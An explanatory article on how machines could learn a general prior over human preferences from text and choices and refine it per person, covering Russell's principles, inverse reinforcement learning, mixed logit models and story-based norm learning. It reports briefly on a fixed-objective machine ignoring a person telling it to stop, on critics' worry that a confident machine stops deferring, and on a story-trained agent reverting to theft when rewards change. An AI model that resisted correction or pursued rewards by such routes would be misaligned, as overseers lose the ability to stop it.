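# Learning a general prior over human preferences from text and observation, and refining it for one person

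## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Preference learning is the part of artificial intelligence and statistics concerned with inferring what people want from what they choose, do and write. A preference here is how much a person would favour one outcome over another, whether the outcomes are two meals or two whole lives. A system that serves many people has to be of some use to each new person before it has seen them choose anything, and then rely less on what is true of people in general as it gathers evidence about that person. Statisticians meet both needs by starting from a population prior, a probability distribution over the preferences of someone about whom nothing is yet known, and revising it for the individual.

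Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that machines build "a general prior about human preferences", covering the whole range of things people care about, and then refine it for each individual they deal with. He described the idea briefly in a June 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*. He said that people learn about other people by reading novels and seeing what the characters choose. Sometimes the author gives the motive, and sometimes the reader has to work it out. Russell thought that books and everyday interaction contain enough of this information for a machine to build the prior. In his example, the machine learns that someone is a vegan and then that the same person voted for Donald Trump, and it has to resolve what he calls two contradictory facts.

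A vegan can vote for Trump without contradiction, and the combination is surprising only if one expects certain tastes to go together. How surprising the vote is, and how much it should change the machine's other guesses, depends on how strongly the prior links diet to politics.

Three years earlier, in the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) had given his reason for trusting text as a source. He said that machines will in time read everything people have written, and that most of it describes human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it. Such accounts provide two sorts of evidence, since an action shows what somebody was prepared to choose, and the upset shows that the result mattered to somebody else. When the host questioned him afterwards, Russell conceded that books are very biased evidence because they dwell on kings, princes and elite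 white men.

### Three principles

The learning is one part of a larger design, which Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, condensed into three principles:

1. The machine's only aim is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Stuart Russell wrote his three principles as a guide for researchers and developers, not as laws for a machine to obey. He was criticizing what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Such a machine would ignore a person shouting at it to stop, because nothing the person does can change the objective. Under the second principle, the shout is evidence that the machine has misjudged what the person wants.

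Russell shows the effect with a small calculation. A robot, Robbie, can book an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet. Its estimate of the booking's value to her is spread evenly from −40 to +60, so booking at once has an expected value of +10, and dropping the plan has a value of 0. Robbie can also explain the plan and let Harriet veto it. There is a 40 per cent chance that she would dislike the hotel and veto the booking, giving a value of 0. In the other 60 per cent of cases she lets it go ahead, and the value averages +30 over the range from 0 to +60. Consulting her is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = +18, which is 8 more than booking at once. This gain comes entirely from the information in Harriet's answer, and it shrinks to zero as Robbie's uncertainty does. Critics therefore object that a machine that has learned enough will stop deferring.

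The calculation also assumes that Harriet judges her own interest correctly. Rohin Shah, who summarised the book and the papers behind it for the Alignment Newsletter, points out that waiting is always among the robot's best options if the human is perfectly rational. If the human makes unpredictable errors, a fairly confident robot may do better by going ahead.

The third principle ties the word "preference" to something observable. Russell thinks it would probably be meaningless to say a person has a preference if it had no effect on any choice they might make, real or hypothetical. He counts books, films and broadcasts as indirect records of behaviour, so novels can be evidence of preferences. Shah accepts most of the design but doubts this step, because a model that links behaviour to preferences sounds to him extremely hard to get completely right. A machine that stays uncertain might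 let people correct the errors as they appear, but it is not obvious to him that this would be enough.

### Preferences, values and one model per person

In the 2017 talk, Russell spoke of human "values" and added that he did not mean the goody-goody kind. In the book he dropped the word, which in ordinary speech refers to what people use to settle moral dilemmas. He meant something closer to the economist's utility, which measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". To test a preference, he imagines a person watching two films, each showing a possible future life in enough detail to count as a virtual experience. The person then says which life they would rather have, or that they have no preference.

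The choice of word matters because a machine that predicts preferences need not share them. Russell's example is an official who takes bribes because his salary will not pay for his children's education. A machine that watches him should conclude that he badly wants his children to do well, not that bribery is good, and should look for ways to help that harm nobody. Similarly, a domestic robot in a vegetarian household can learn to predict what vegetarians like to eat and still cook meat for the neighbours when they borrow it.

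It also bears on the common complaint that nobody can say whose values a machine should have. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, recounts an exchange with Russell. Gardels had argued that no conception of the good life suits all times, places and peoples. Russell answered that nobody he knew of in the field wanted to install a single universal set of values, and he referred Gardels to a passage of *Human Compatible*. In it, Russell proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating the predictions as highly uncertain. In principle, a machine could keep a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. Russell notes that Facebook already maintained more than two billion individual profiles.

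The comparison with Facebook shows only that the number of models is no obstacle. Choosing the next item in a feed takes far less information about a person than ranking two lives, and nobody supplies enough evidence about themselves to build a model that can do the latter from scratch. Russell argues more convincingly later in the book that machines will seldom have to start from scratch, because human preferences have a great deal in common and machines can share what they learn. He imagines household robots that leave the factory with a broad prior for the American market and arrive in Berkeley, where they find that members of the local Green Party are more likely than the average American to be vegetarian, recycle and use public transport. The next robot to enter a Green household can adjust its expectations at once, and can still revise them if the household drives monster trucks. If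 one model per person is feasible, it is because each model can use what was learned in building the others. Separate models do not settle what a machine should do when two people want incompatible things, which Russell discusses separately.

### Inferring aims from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring aims from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a numerical reward and the machine finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. In the inverse problem, the machine is given the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Russell developed the method in 1998, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). He and two colleagues hoped to train simulated insects to move like real flies and cockroaches, but none of them knew what reward a cockroach is pursuing. Russell noticed his own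 gait change as he walked to the supermarket over uneven paving, and realised that they should try to learn the reward from the gait. Economists had studied a similar problem under another name since the late 1970s.

The best-known success is in helicopter aerobatics, where Pieter Abbeel's algorithm learned what path an expert pilot was trying to fly and then flew it better than the pilot did. Copying the pilot's control movements works badly because conditions differ slightly on every flight.

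*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) gives the usual definition of inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Stunt flying suits the method because an expert pilot mostly does what he is trying to do. The method is harder to apply to people choosing meals, jobs or spouses. Russell told Quanta Magazine that his two main worries were how far human behaviour is from rational and how much preferences change.

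Another assumption is that the person acts as though nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) do not assume this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the situation as a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is. They prove that the behaviour that would be best if the human were alone is then no longer best, since she can benefit from putting effort into teaching. For example, a surgeon with a student beside her explains each cut and points out mistakes to avoid, which she would have no reason to do alone. An observer who did not account for her teaching would misread what she was doing.

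### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Russell describes the learning in the language of Bayesian statistics. The prior is the probability that the observer gives to each possible preference before seeing the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if a given preference were the true one. When the evidence is a choice, the likelihood comes from a choice model, which is an assumed rule for how people with given preferences choose, including how often they choose against those preferences. The posterior is the probability of each preference after the observer sees the evidence, and it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

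Suppose Robbie wants to find out whether Harriet prefers aisle seats. An airline assigns her a window seat, and Robbie sees her accept it without looking at the seat map. This situation comes from Russell, but the numbers here are invented.

| Harriet's preference | Prior | Likelihood of accepting without looking | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers the aisle | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 8% |
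| Roughly indifferent | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 37% |
| Prefers the window | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 55% |

The products add up to 0.49, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. One lazy click lowers the probability that she strongly prefers the aisle from 40 to 8 per cent.

Much of that fall depends on the middle column. Russell adds that Harriet probably noticed which seat she had and probably was not in a hurry. If she was rushing for a train, she might have accepted any seat, even with a strong preference for the aisle. If the first two likelihoods are raised to 0.50 and 0.70 and the third is left alone, the posterior for a strong aisle preference is 29 per cent. The prior and the click are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how people behave, which is the part of the calculation that the observer can least easily check.

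The prior can also do damage by leaving out a preference that the person has, because no amount of evidence raises a probability of zero. In another of Russell's examples, Robbie's prior allows only values between 25 and 75 cents for a paperclip, but Harriet values one at 12 cents. As evidence accumulates, Robbie assigns increasing probability to 25 cents, the nearest value its prior allows. Statisticians call a model misspecified when the truth lies outside what it can represent. Russell proposes giving some probability, however small, to every logically possible preference. He admits that this is hard when the prior omits a whole concern that nobody thought to list, such as the colour of the sky, and in 2019 he knew of no working system that could do it.

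### The two-level model

The seat example takes its prior as given. A hierarchical model shows where the prior can come from, because it describes the population and the individual together. A standard version has two lines:

```
b_i ~ Normal(m, S)

P(person i chooses option j) = exp(x_j · b_i) / Σ_k exp(x_k · b_i)
```

Here x_j lists the attributes of option j, such as a journey's price, length in hours and number of changes, and b_i lists person i's preference weights, one for each attribute. The first line is the population prior, which treats each person's weights as a draw from a normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several quantities at once. An option's score, x_j · b_i, is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by its weight. The second line is the choice model, which makes the chance of picking an option proportional to the exponential of its score. The sum in the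 denominator, over all the options on offer, makes the chances add up to one.

Suppose a train costs £30 and takes two hours, while a coach costs £15 and takes four (these numbers too are invented). Someone with weights of −0.1 per pound and −1.5 per hour scores the train at −6 and the coach at −7.5, and takes the train 82 per cent of the time. The ratio of the two weights gives the value this person places on an hour, which is £15. A student with weights of −0.2 and −1.0 values an hour at £5, scores the train at −8 and the coach at −7, and takes the train only 27 per cent of the time. If both of the first traveller's weights are doubled, an hour is still worth £15, but the chance of taking the train rises to 95 per cent. The size of the weights therefore describes how consistently a person chooses, and when the weights are small the choices look haphazard.

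The mean m holds the weights of the average traveller. The covariance S describes how people differ around that average. Its diagonal entries give the spread of each weight. Nearly everyone dislikes paying more, for example, but the dislike of changing trains may vary a lot. The other entries record which tastes go together. If people who hate long journeys also tend to hate changes, one choice about journey time also shifts the guess about how much that person dislikes changes. For meals, the attributes might be price, spiciness and whether the dish contains meat or dairy, and these entries would then hold any link between avoiding meat and avoiding dairy. If political attributes were added, they would also hold the link that makes Russell's vegan surprising.

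S also determines how much the model's estimate for a new person depends on data from other people. If S is very small, the model treats everyone as average and a person's own choices hardly change the estimate, whereas if S is very large, the model learns each person's weights almost from scratch. Between these extremes, the estimate starts at m and moves towards the person's own weights as the model observes their choices.

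The normal distribution is convenient, but it has only one peak. If most people mildly like meat and a minority refuse it outright, the distribution of preferences has two peaks, and a normal distribution will overestimate how many people fall between them.

*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses this form. It prompts a large language model to state a new user's likely trade-offs in plain terms, such as the value of an hour, and converts the answers into a prior over weights of this kind. A Bayesian learner then refines the prior as the user makes choices. In 2017 Russell still described machines that read with understanding as a future development. In *Agentic-Priors*, a system trained on text supplies the first guess at a user's preferences, though only for narrow choices rather than whole lives.

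The builders first train a model of what people in general want, using stories and other text, recorded choices and everyday behaviour. They then have to check whose preferences it has learned. The model provides a first guess about a new person, which is revised using that person's words and choices, some of which may contradict it. Some of those choices will be mistakes and others will reflect a change of mind, so the model has to distinguish both from settled preferences. The last steps are to test the model on choices it was not trained on and then to act on it.

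## Learning what people in general want from stories and other text

Russell did not explain how a machine would derive a prior from a novel. It would have to turn sentences into numbers, or at least into a ranking of the outcomes that people might face. Researchers have tried three methods. They have rewarded a learning agent for acting out the events in a set of stories, trained a classifier on sentences already labelled with a verdict, and elicited judgements that language models learned from general text. Most of this work concerns norms, which are shared expectations about how one should behave, and which are evidence about preferences rather than preferences themselves.

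### Quixote

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology introduced Quixote in 2016, a system that lets people who cannot program train an artificial agent by telling it stories. The user supplies many short accounts of the same task. Quixote groups sentences that mean roughly the same thing, so that "she went to the bank" and "he walked over to the bank" become one plot event, and discards sentences that fit no group. It then works out the orders in which the events can happen and arranges the resulting plots in a tree. Each path from the root to the end of a branch is one acceptable way to do the task.

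The tree then becomes a reward function. When the agent does something that matches the next event on its branch, it earns a reward and moves one step along the tree. The reward is larger for events that appear in more of the stories, on the assumption that storytellers mention what matters. The agent's state includes its place in the tree, so that an agent rewarded for entering a shop can't keep collecting the reward by going in and out of the door.

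Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl tested the system in *Learning from Stories* using Pharmacy World, a small grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring medicine home. Strong drugs are better than weak ones but require a prescription as well as money, and a medical examination fails to produce a prescription a quarter of the time. The agent can obtain things honestly or steal them, and stealing takes fewer steps. For this test the researchers wrote all 213 stories themselves, which gave a tree of 827 nodes, and matched the plot events to the agent's actions by hand. The agent earned 10 points for each new plot event, scaled by the share of stories that contained it, and lost 1 point for anything else.

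After 200,000 practice runs, the agent never stole. It went to the clinic to be examined, asked for money at the bank and withdrew it, then asked for the strong drugs, bought them and went home. If the clinic gave it no prescription, it tried the doctor's office after the bank, and if that failed too, it bought the weak drugs.

Eighty-three people then watched pairs of replays and picked the more humanlike one. In 108 comparisons between the story-trained agent and an agent rewarded only for bringing drugs home, they chose the story-trained agent 74 times and the other agent 20 times. In 91 comparisons between the story-trained agent and a script based on what human players had done, they chose the agent 14 times and the script 42 times. The script and the agent behaved identically when the first examination succeeded. When it failed, the human players kept trying to get a prescription before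 doing anything else, whereas the agent stopped at the bank on the way because the route was shorter.

This reward doesn't penalize stealing. The agent pays because paying is in the stories and earns points. Harrison and colleagues tested this by deleting single events from the tree, to imitate software that fails to match a sentence to an action. Most deletions did no harm, but when they deleted the withdrawal of money or the purchase of either drug, the agent went back to stealing because the extra steps no longer earned points. It also stole when automatic matching linked "buy strong drugs" both to purchasing the drugs and to picking them up, unless the reward for purchasing was large enough to make up for the extra step.

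Matching plot events to actions is sensitive to the threshold for resemblance. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, a paper on the same system, did use stories from the public, collected through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Their software compared the wording of each plot event with the label of each available action and dropped events that resembled none of them. A loose threshold left 2,936 distinct plots, and a strict one left 3.

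Quixote therefore learns a set of acceptable ways to complete one task. The agent in Pharmacy World did not learn that people object to theft, and it would need new stories to learn how to buy bread.

### A classifier trained on a comic strip

A general prior has to apply to situations that don't appear in the stories it was learned from. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) tried to achieve this by learning from judgments of behavior instead of plots. Most stories leave these judgments out because their writers assume readers can supply them, so the team used *Goofus and Gallant*, a strip that has run in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s. Its two boys face the same everyday situations, and Gallant always behaves properly while Goofus always behaves badly, so each sentence's label is the name of the boy it describes. The team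 used only strips from 1995 to 2017 because manners had changed since the early ones. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns in the resulting 1,387 sentences, then used half for training and half for testing.

The best model was BERT, a language model that Google had trained on general text. Without any training on the comic, it labelled 61.4 per cent of the test sentences correctly, and with training it reached 90.8 per cent. Twenty people who labelled sentences from the comic agreed with the comic's labels 81.8 per cent of the time. The trained model scored higher than these people, but it had probably learned something about the comic's writers as well as about manners, since the right answer was defined as whatever the writers had Gallant do.

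To see whether the model had learned anything more general, the team also tried it on *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook of ready-made plots for novelists, and on fans' plot summaries of series and films such as *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. Five crowd workers labelled each sentence.

| Source | Sentences in the test set | Best accuracy after training on the comic only | Best accuracy after further training on the source | Accuracy from always giving the commoner label |
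|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | 555 | 74.1% | 83.8% | about 74% |
| Science-fiction summaries | 445 | 73.1% | 87.4% | about 63% |

The last column follows from the precision and recall that Frazier and colleagues report. On *Plotto*, the model trained on the comic was no more accurate than a program that gave every sentence the same label. But it was not merely guessing, because its labels had a correlation of 0.34 with the raters' labels, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The best correlation for science fiction was 0.43. On these figures, the model is a weak prior that improves a great deal with some labelled examples from the new source, though the team calls it a strong one.

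The tests were also easier than they look. The team first removed overtly racist or misogynistic plots from *Plotto*, which cut the plot points from 1,462 to 900. It then dropped every plot point on which more than one of the five raters dissented, leaving 555, and every science-fiction sentence on which any rater dissented, which cut those from 800 to 445. Excluding the bigoted plots from training is understandable, but a model trained on everything people have written would encounter many of them.

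Losing the disagreements matters more. Around two in five sentences divided the raters, and those sentences were the team's best evidence of how people differ (S in the two-level model). The remaining sentences could show only how well the model predicted the majority's opinion where the majority was overwhelming. That majority was also American. The team acknowledges that the comic reflects Western, and specifically American, norms, and stories in other languages may carry different morals.

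The same group then used the classifier to influence an agent's behaviour. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) built three small text-based worlds so that the classifier could score a description of each available action. Crowd workers wrote three descriptions of every action, and the classifier gave each description a "normative" and a "non-normative" score. One version of the agent multiplied the task reward by the normative score, and a second multiplied it by the difference between the two scores. A third left the reward unchanged and used the difference to re-rank the agent's options at every step, a technique called policy shaping.

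In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery, and the quickest way is to beat an informant and shoot the robbers. An agent with only the task reward came to favour that route. The two agents trained with an altered reward almost always took the longer route, in which the hero does the informant a favour and persuades the robbers to surrender. In Clerk World, the agent stamps forms in a post office and loses the reward for one form each time it stops to help somebody. Only the policy-shaping agent helped people much, and it earned about 40 per cent of the highest task score. The designer can make it more or less helpful by scaling the classifier's output, but the classifier does not measure how much task reward helping someone is worth.

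The classifier's labels were often odd. On average, it leaned towards "normative" for making fun of others, annoying team-mates and shooting robbers, and towards "non-normative" for going south. The wording of the descriptions also mattered. With one of the three sets used in Superhero World, the classifier reversed some labels, and the agent mixed violent actions with peaceful ones.

The result from the third world, a playground, is hard to interpret. About 40 per cent of two agents' actions were normative, but the team counted any action as normative if it neither served the task nor made it fail, which, read literally, includes annoying a team-mate.

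### Judgements already present in language models

Larger language models may not need a comic to learn what people want. A model that learns to predict the next word of novels, news reports and online arguments has to predict what people will do and how others will react, so it also learns a good deal about what they approve of. This knowledge is hard to extract because a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, continues a text and does not reliably answer questions about it.

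Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used a procedure called Internal Coherence Maximization. It starts with unlabelled claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and randomly labels a few of them true or false. It then labels more claims and revises earlier labels, searching for the set that fits together best. A set scores well if the model can predict each label from all the others, and it loses points for contradictions, such as calling A better than B and B better than A. If the model has a firm notion of bad behaviour, the best-fitting labels should follow it. The researchers used people's judgements only afterwards, to check the result.

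The team tried this on four open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, all far behind the leading systems of 2026. The first test used 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday conduct. Asked directly, the smallest Llama base model did only slightly better than chance, and the largest got about 75 per cent right. With the new procedure, every model got at least 81 per cent right, which was better than the assistant versions of the same models. Training a model on its own labels worked about as well as training it on human labels.

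A second benchmark, ETHICS, covers several kinds of moral question. On everyday right and wrong, the procedure raised the accuracy of a small model called Mistral from 67 to 96 per cent. The gains were smallest on the questions closest to preference, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. In one example, someone plays hide-and-seek with a little brother all afternoon, and he either giggles each time he is found or gets so tired that he naps without whining. On these questions, Mistral's accuracy rose from 49 to 60 per cent, and the largest Llama model's from 76 to 82.

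Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak result to the difficulty of adding up consequences across many people, but the hide-and-seek question hardly requires that. The models may have learned more about what people condemn than about what they enjoy. If so, a prior drawn from them will be least reliable where Russell's proposal most depends on it.

The team also trained a reward model, a function that usually scores answers by predicted human preference, to predict moral judgements. After training on 4,000 claims labelled by the procedure, its predictions matched people's judgements of new claims 71 to 75 per cent of the time, close to the result for a reward model trained on human labels.

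Like the tests of the comic-strip classifier, ETHICS leaves out contested cases, because it excludes items on which its American, Canadian and British raters disagreed. The elicitation procedure adds another bias because it searches for one coherent set of answers. If the model has absorbed two moral outlooks from two sorts of writer, the procedure will tend to settle on one of them. This makes it good for estimating the mean of a population prior but poor for estimating its spread. *Agentic-Priors* at least requests the spread, though accuracy on moral labels does not measure how well such a prior predicts people's choices.

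### What writers leave out

People seldom write down what everybody knows. Researchers call the resulting distortion reporting bias, and most of them trace its study in language processing to a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) repeats the well-known example that the word pair "people murder" is more likely in text than "people breathe". *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common.

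The bias comes from ordinary conversational habits. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects it with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The same paper found that writers mention an object's colour less often if the object has only one typical colour. The bias affects human learners too. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals fit the incomplete information sighted people give about those colours. Russell's reader of novels makes up for such gaps with a lifetime of living among other people, experience that a machine with only text lacks.

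The wants people share most widely are the ones they are least likely to mention. Few novels state that the heroine wants to keep breathing. Russell's example of a concern that nobody thinks to list is the colour of the sky, which is missing from most books for the same reason that it is missing from a designer's list. A prior built from raw counts of mentions would give such concerns too little weight and overestimate how much people want things like revenge and buried treasure. A builder can look for this error by asking the model how common various wants are and comparing its answers with a survey, which has to include some wants that are too dull to write about.

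There are partial remedies. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* reports that language models have gained the missing information from large collections of commonsense facts that researchers compiled for this purpose. Size also seems to help. Smaller language models exaggerate reporting bias, but Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked the much larger GPT-3 and PaLM for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of it. Colour is a fairly easy case, because people do sometimes write that grass is green. It is harder to check whether the same holds for preferences that almost nobody puts into words.

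Stories also leave out the steps between events. "She drove to the bank" omits hundreds of small movements of the wheel and pedals. Quixote uses reinforcement learning to fill these gaps with the most efficient sequence of actions that leads from one event to the next. This worked in Pharmacy World except when the missing step was paying. The sign of this problem is that the agent completes every event in the plot but does things in between that no person would do. Novels could not have taught Abbeel's helicopter its stunts. For skilled actions, the agent should instead learn by watching someone who has the skill.

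The comic-strip classifier lacks context in another way, because it reads one sentence at a time. Given only "He smashed the window and climbed in", it cannot distinguish a burglar from a firefighter.

### Fiction full of trouble

*Plotto* rests on the theory that "Purpose, opposed by obstacle, yields conflict", and most fiction follows some version of it. Stories therefore contain far more wrongdoing than ordinary life does. The crowdsourced stories that Harrison and Riedl gave to Quixote were about a bank robbery. When they rewarded the system only for ending the scene, the police arrived at once and arrested the robber before he had taken anything. The researchers classed this as a failure because the system skipped the story instead of acting out the robbery the way people tell it.

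That is a sensible goal for video-game characters, the intended use, but it shows that Quixote's standard of good behaviour depends entirely on which stories are chosen. The rule used in Pharmacy World gives higher rewards for more common events, so an agent that learned from crime novels under that rule would earn a high reward for drawing a gun.

Builders can deal with this by choosing wholesome stories, adding judgements of the characters, or deleting the worst plots. Each method requires people to supply some of the judgement that the text was supposed to provide. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, suggest ordinary behaviour as a cleaner source, assuming that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing. In one of their tests, a robot on its way to fetch milk learned to go round quiet babies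 and comfort crying ones. The human data came from a simulation that followed those two rules with 95 per cent probability, so the test shows only that the method can pass on good conduct already in the data.

Accounts of bad conduct can also affect a model after training. For *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 300 narratives. A hundred were first-person accounts of killings based on real criminal cases, and the rest described everyday violence, deception, invasions of privacy and mistreatment of vulnerable people. Ten language models answered a standard set of moral questions with and without the narratives in the prompt. After reading the accounts of killings, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 60 to 49 per cent and Mistral-7B's from 53 to 39, while Nemotron-49B's hardly changed. Errors increased most on morally ambiguous questions and those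 about vulnerable people.

Yu and colleagues report no comparison with harmless text of the same length, so any long, irrelevant preamble may cause some of the decline. Two of their other results suggest that the content matters. First-person narratives caused a larger decline than third-person versions of the same events, and stories about the neglect of vulnerable people caused the largest decline on questions about such people. The word "corrupts" in the title fits only some of the models. GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more tolerant of mild wrongdoing, but several others became too strict and condemned harmless everyday behaviour.

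This matters for a system that asks a language model about people in general when one person's history is already in the model's context. If a user has just described years of bullying and betrayal, the model may give a more pessimistic account of what most people want, and evidence about one person would then distort the population prior. A builder can test for this by asking the same general questions with and without the user's story. The simplest precaution is to obtain the prior first, in a fresh session. Yu and colleagues propose other defences, such as periodic reminders of ethical principles and checks on the model's intermediate reasoning, but give no results for them.

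### Characters, readers and approval

One plot in *Plotto* concerns a man heavily in debt who tries to save himself from ruin by forging a friend's name on a note. The raters judged it non-normative. That label records only readers' disapproval, but the plot contains other evidence about preferences. The man wants to avoid ruin, as almost anyone would, and is willing to cheat a friend to do so, which is less common. The friend would presumably object. A system that treated characters' wishes as the wishes of people in general would make the opposite mistake and conclude that people generally want to commit forgery. The plot also isn't evidence that its author wants more forgery.

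Russell's example of the official who takes bribes to educate his children needs the same care. To learn properly from the forger's story, a system would have to record who wanted what, who did what and who minded, and treat each as evidence about a different person. Neither Quixote nor the comic-strip classifier does this. A builder can test a model by giving the same wish to a hero in one story and a villain in another. If the model's estimate of how many people share the wish changes, it is confusing the wish with the character.

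Even when the classifier judges behavior correctly, its output may reveal little about what anyone wants. Al Nahian and colleagues give "He finished his chores before playing" as an example of the classifier's input. Adults approve of this behavior, and a children's magazine has a reason to print the example because many children would rather play first. Gallant's conduct is therefore misleading evidence of what children want, and Goofus's is probably more accurate.

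The labels in these studies do not always measure approval, either. For *Plotto*, Frazier and colleagues asked raters whether the behaviour would be surprising in context. A desperate man's forgery can be less surprising than someone giving a fortune to a stranger, even though only the forgery is wrong.

Statements about human rights raise a similar problem. Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether models would affirm that each of 213 groups of people has various rights. The base models failed about 12 per cent of the time, and the elicitation procedure reduced this to about 4 per cent. All the models made far fewer errors when the statement was that the group *should* have the right. The team treats the failures as social bias, and some surely are. But the test includes people from North Korea and the right to leave any country, and a model that denies they have this right may be describing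 their situation accurately.

A prior that equates approval with desire will overestimate how often people choose the approved option, such as eating a salad or finishing a chore. The error will show up when a builder tests the prior on choices where duty and inclination conflict. The two-level model can use norms without this error by treating other people's approval as one attribute of an option, like its price or the time it takes, with a weight that varies from person to person. A classifier or a language model can estimate whether others would approve of an option, but estimating the weight requires records of choices where people had to give up something they would enjoy to gain approval.

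## Learning what people in general want from choices and everyday behaviour

People's choices can show how much they value one thing relative to another, which stories and moral verdicts leave out. Everyday behaviour also reveals preferences that writers skip because they are too ordinary. For example, almost everyone steps round a puddle.

### A walker and a café

In an invented example, an observer watches a man choose between two routes to work, a fast one and a slow one that passes a café. Before he chooses, the observer thinks it 80 per cent likely that he mainly values time and 20 per cent likely that he wants coffee. The utility of each route to him depends on which explanation is true. The man takes the slow route.

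| Explanation | Prior | Utility of fast route | Utility of slow route | Probability of slow route | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He values time | 0.80 | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.095 | 0.39 |
| He wants coffee | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.146 | 0.61 |

The choice model makes the probability of each route proportional to the exponential of its utility. A man who values time therefore takes the slow route with probability 1 / (e² + 1), or 0.12, and a man who wants coffee takes it with probability e / (1 + e), or 0.73. If he takes the slow route, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.61 that he wants coffee. If he takes the slow route past the café again the next day, the probability rises to 0.90, and if he takes the fast route instead, it falls to 0.32. This is a very small example of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. For longer behaviour, such as crossing a city,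 a program calculates how good each step is for reaching a goal and applies the same rule to every step.

Researchers call someone who chooses in this way Boltzmann-rational. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) gives the usual form, which multiplies the utilities by a parameter β. Like the size of the weights in the two-level model, β sets how consistently the person chooses. Whatever its value, mistakes are most common when two options are nearly equally good, and Freedman thinks this realistic feature probably explains why the rule works well in practice. The table uses β = 1. For the same walk, the probability of choosing coffee is 0.37 when β is 0.5 and 0.92 when β is 2.

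An observer can learn β along with the preference. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that estimates which object an agent prefers and how directly it moves towards its goals. The benchmark shows eight short scenes of an agent's behaviour, then tests whether a program rates an out-of-character ending as less plausible than an expected one. When the endings depended on the agent's preferences, the model was right for 99.7 per cent of pairs, while three neural networks scored between 26 and 48 per cent (chance is 50). However, the agents move in a simple grid world, and the model does not learn its prior from a population of agents.

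The observer has also considered only two explanations for the walker's route. The walker may dislike the hill on the fast route or hope to meet a friend, and the observer cannot tell which of all the possible preferences he has just by watching him walk.

### Estimating the population and the person together

The 80 and 20 per cent used so far were assumed, but the observer can estimate them by watching enough walkers. Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 take the slow route (the numbers are again invented). If a share c of them want coffee, the expected proportion on the slow route is 0.12 × (1 − c) + 0.73 × c, which equals 0.40 when c is about 0.46. With that prior, a single slow walk makes it 84 per cent likely that the walker wants coffee.

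This estimate depends on the assumed utilities, and one day's count cannot test them. Everybody might take the slow route on 40 per cent of days, or 40 per cent of people might take it every day. Observing the same people on a second day distinguishes the two cases, because 16 per cent of them take the slow route on both days in the first case and 40 per cent do in the second. To measure how people differ, a builder therefore needs several choices from each person and a record of who made which.

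Researchers in transport and marketing have long fitted the two-level model to data of this kind. Transport researchers call it mixed logit, because it averages the exponential choice rule, known as the logit, over the weights found in the population. They look for the m and S that make everyone's recorded choices most probable:

```
L(m, S) = Π_i ∫ [ Π_t P(choice t of person i | b) ] · Normal(b; m, S) db
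```

For each person, the program calculates the probability of all their choices given one possible set of weights b, then averages that probability over every possible b, counting each in proportion to how common it is in the population. This average has no exact formula, so the program estimates it from many random draws of b. It multiplies the averages for all the people together, then adjusts m and S and repeats the calculation until the fit stops improving.

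Hierarchical Bayes, the version common in marketing, treats m and S as uncertain too. The program starts with rough values and alternates between two steps. It first draws a plausible b_i for each person, given the current m and S and that person's choices. It then draws a new m close to the average of the b_i values and a new S close to their spread. After thousands of rounds, the draws describe both the population and each person in it.

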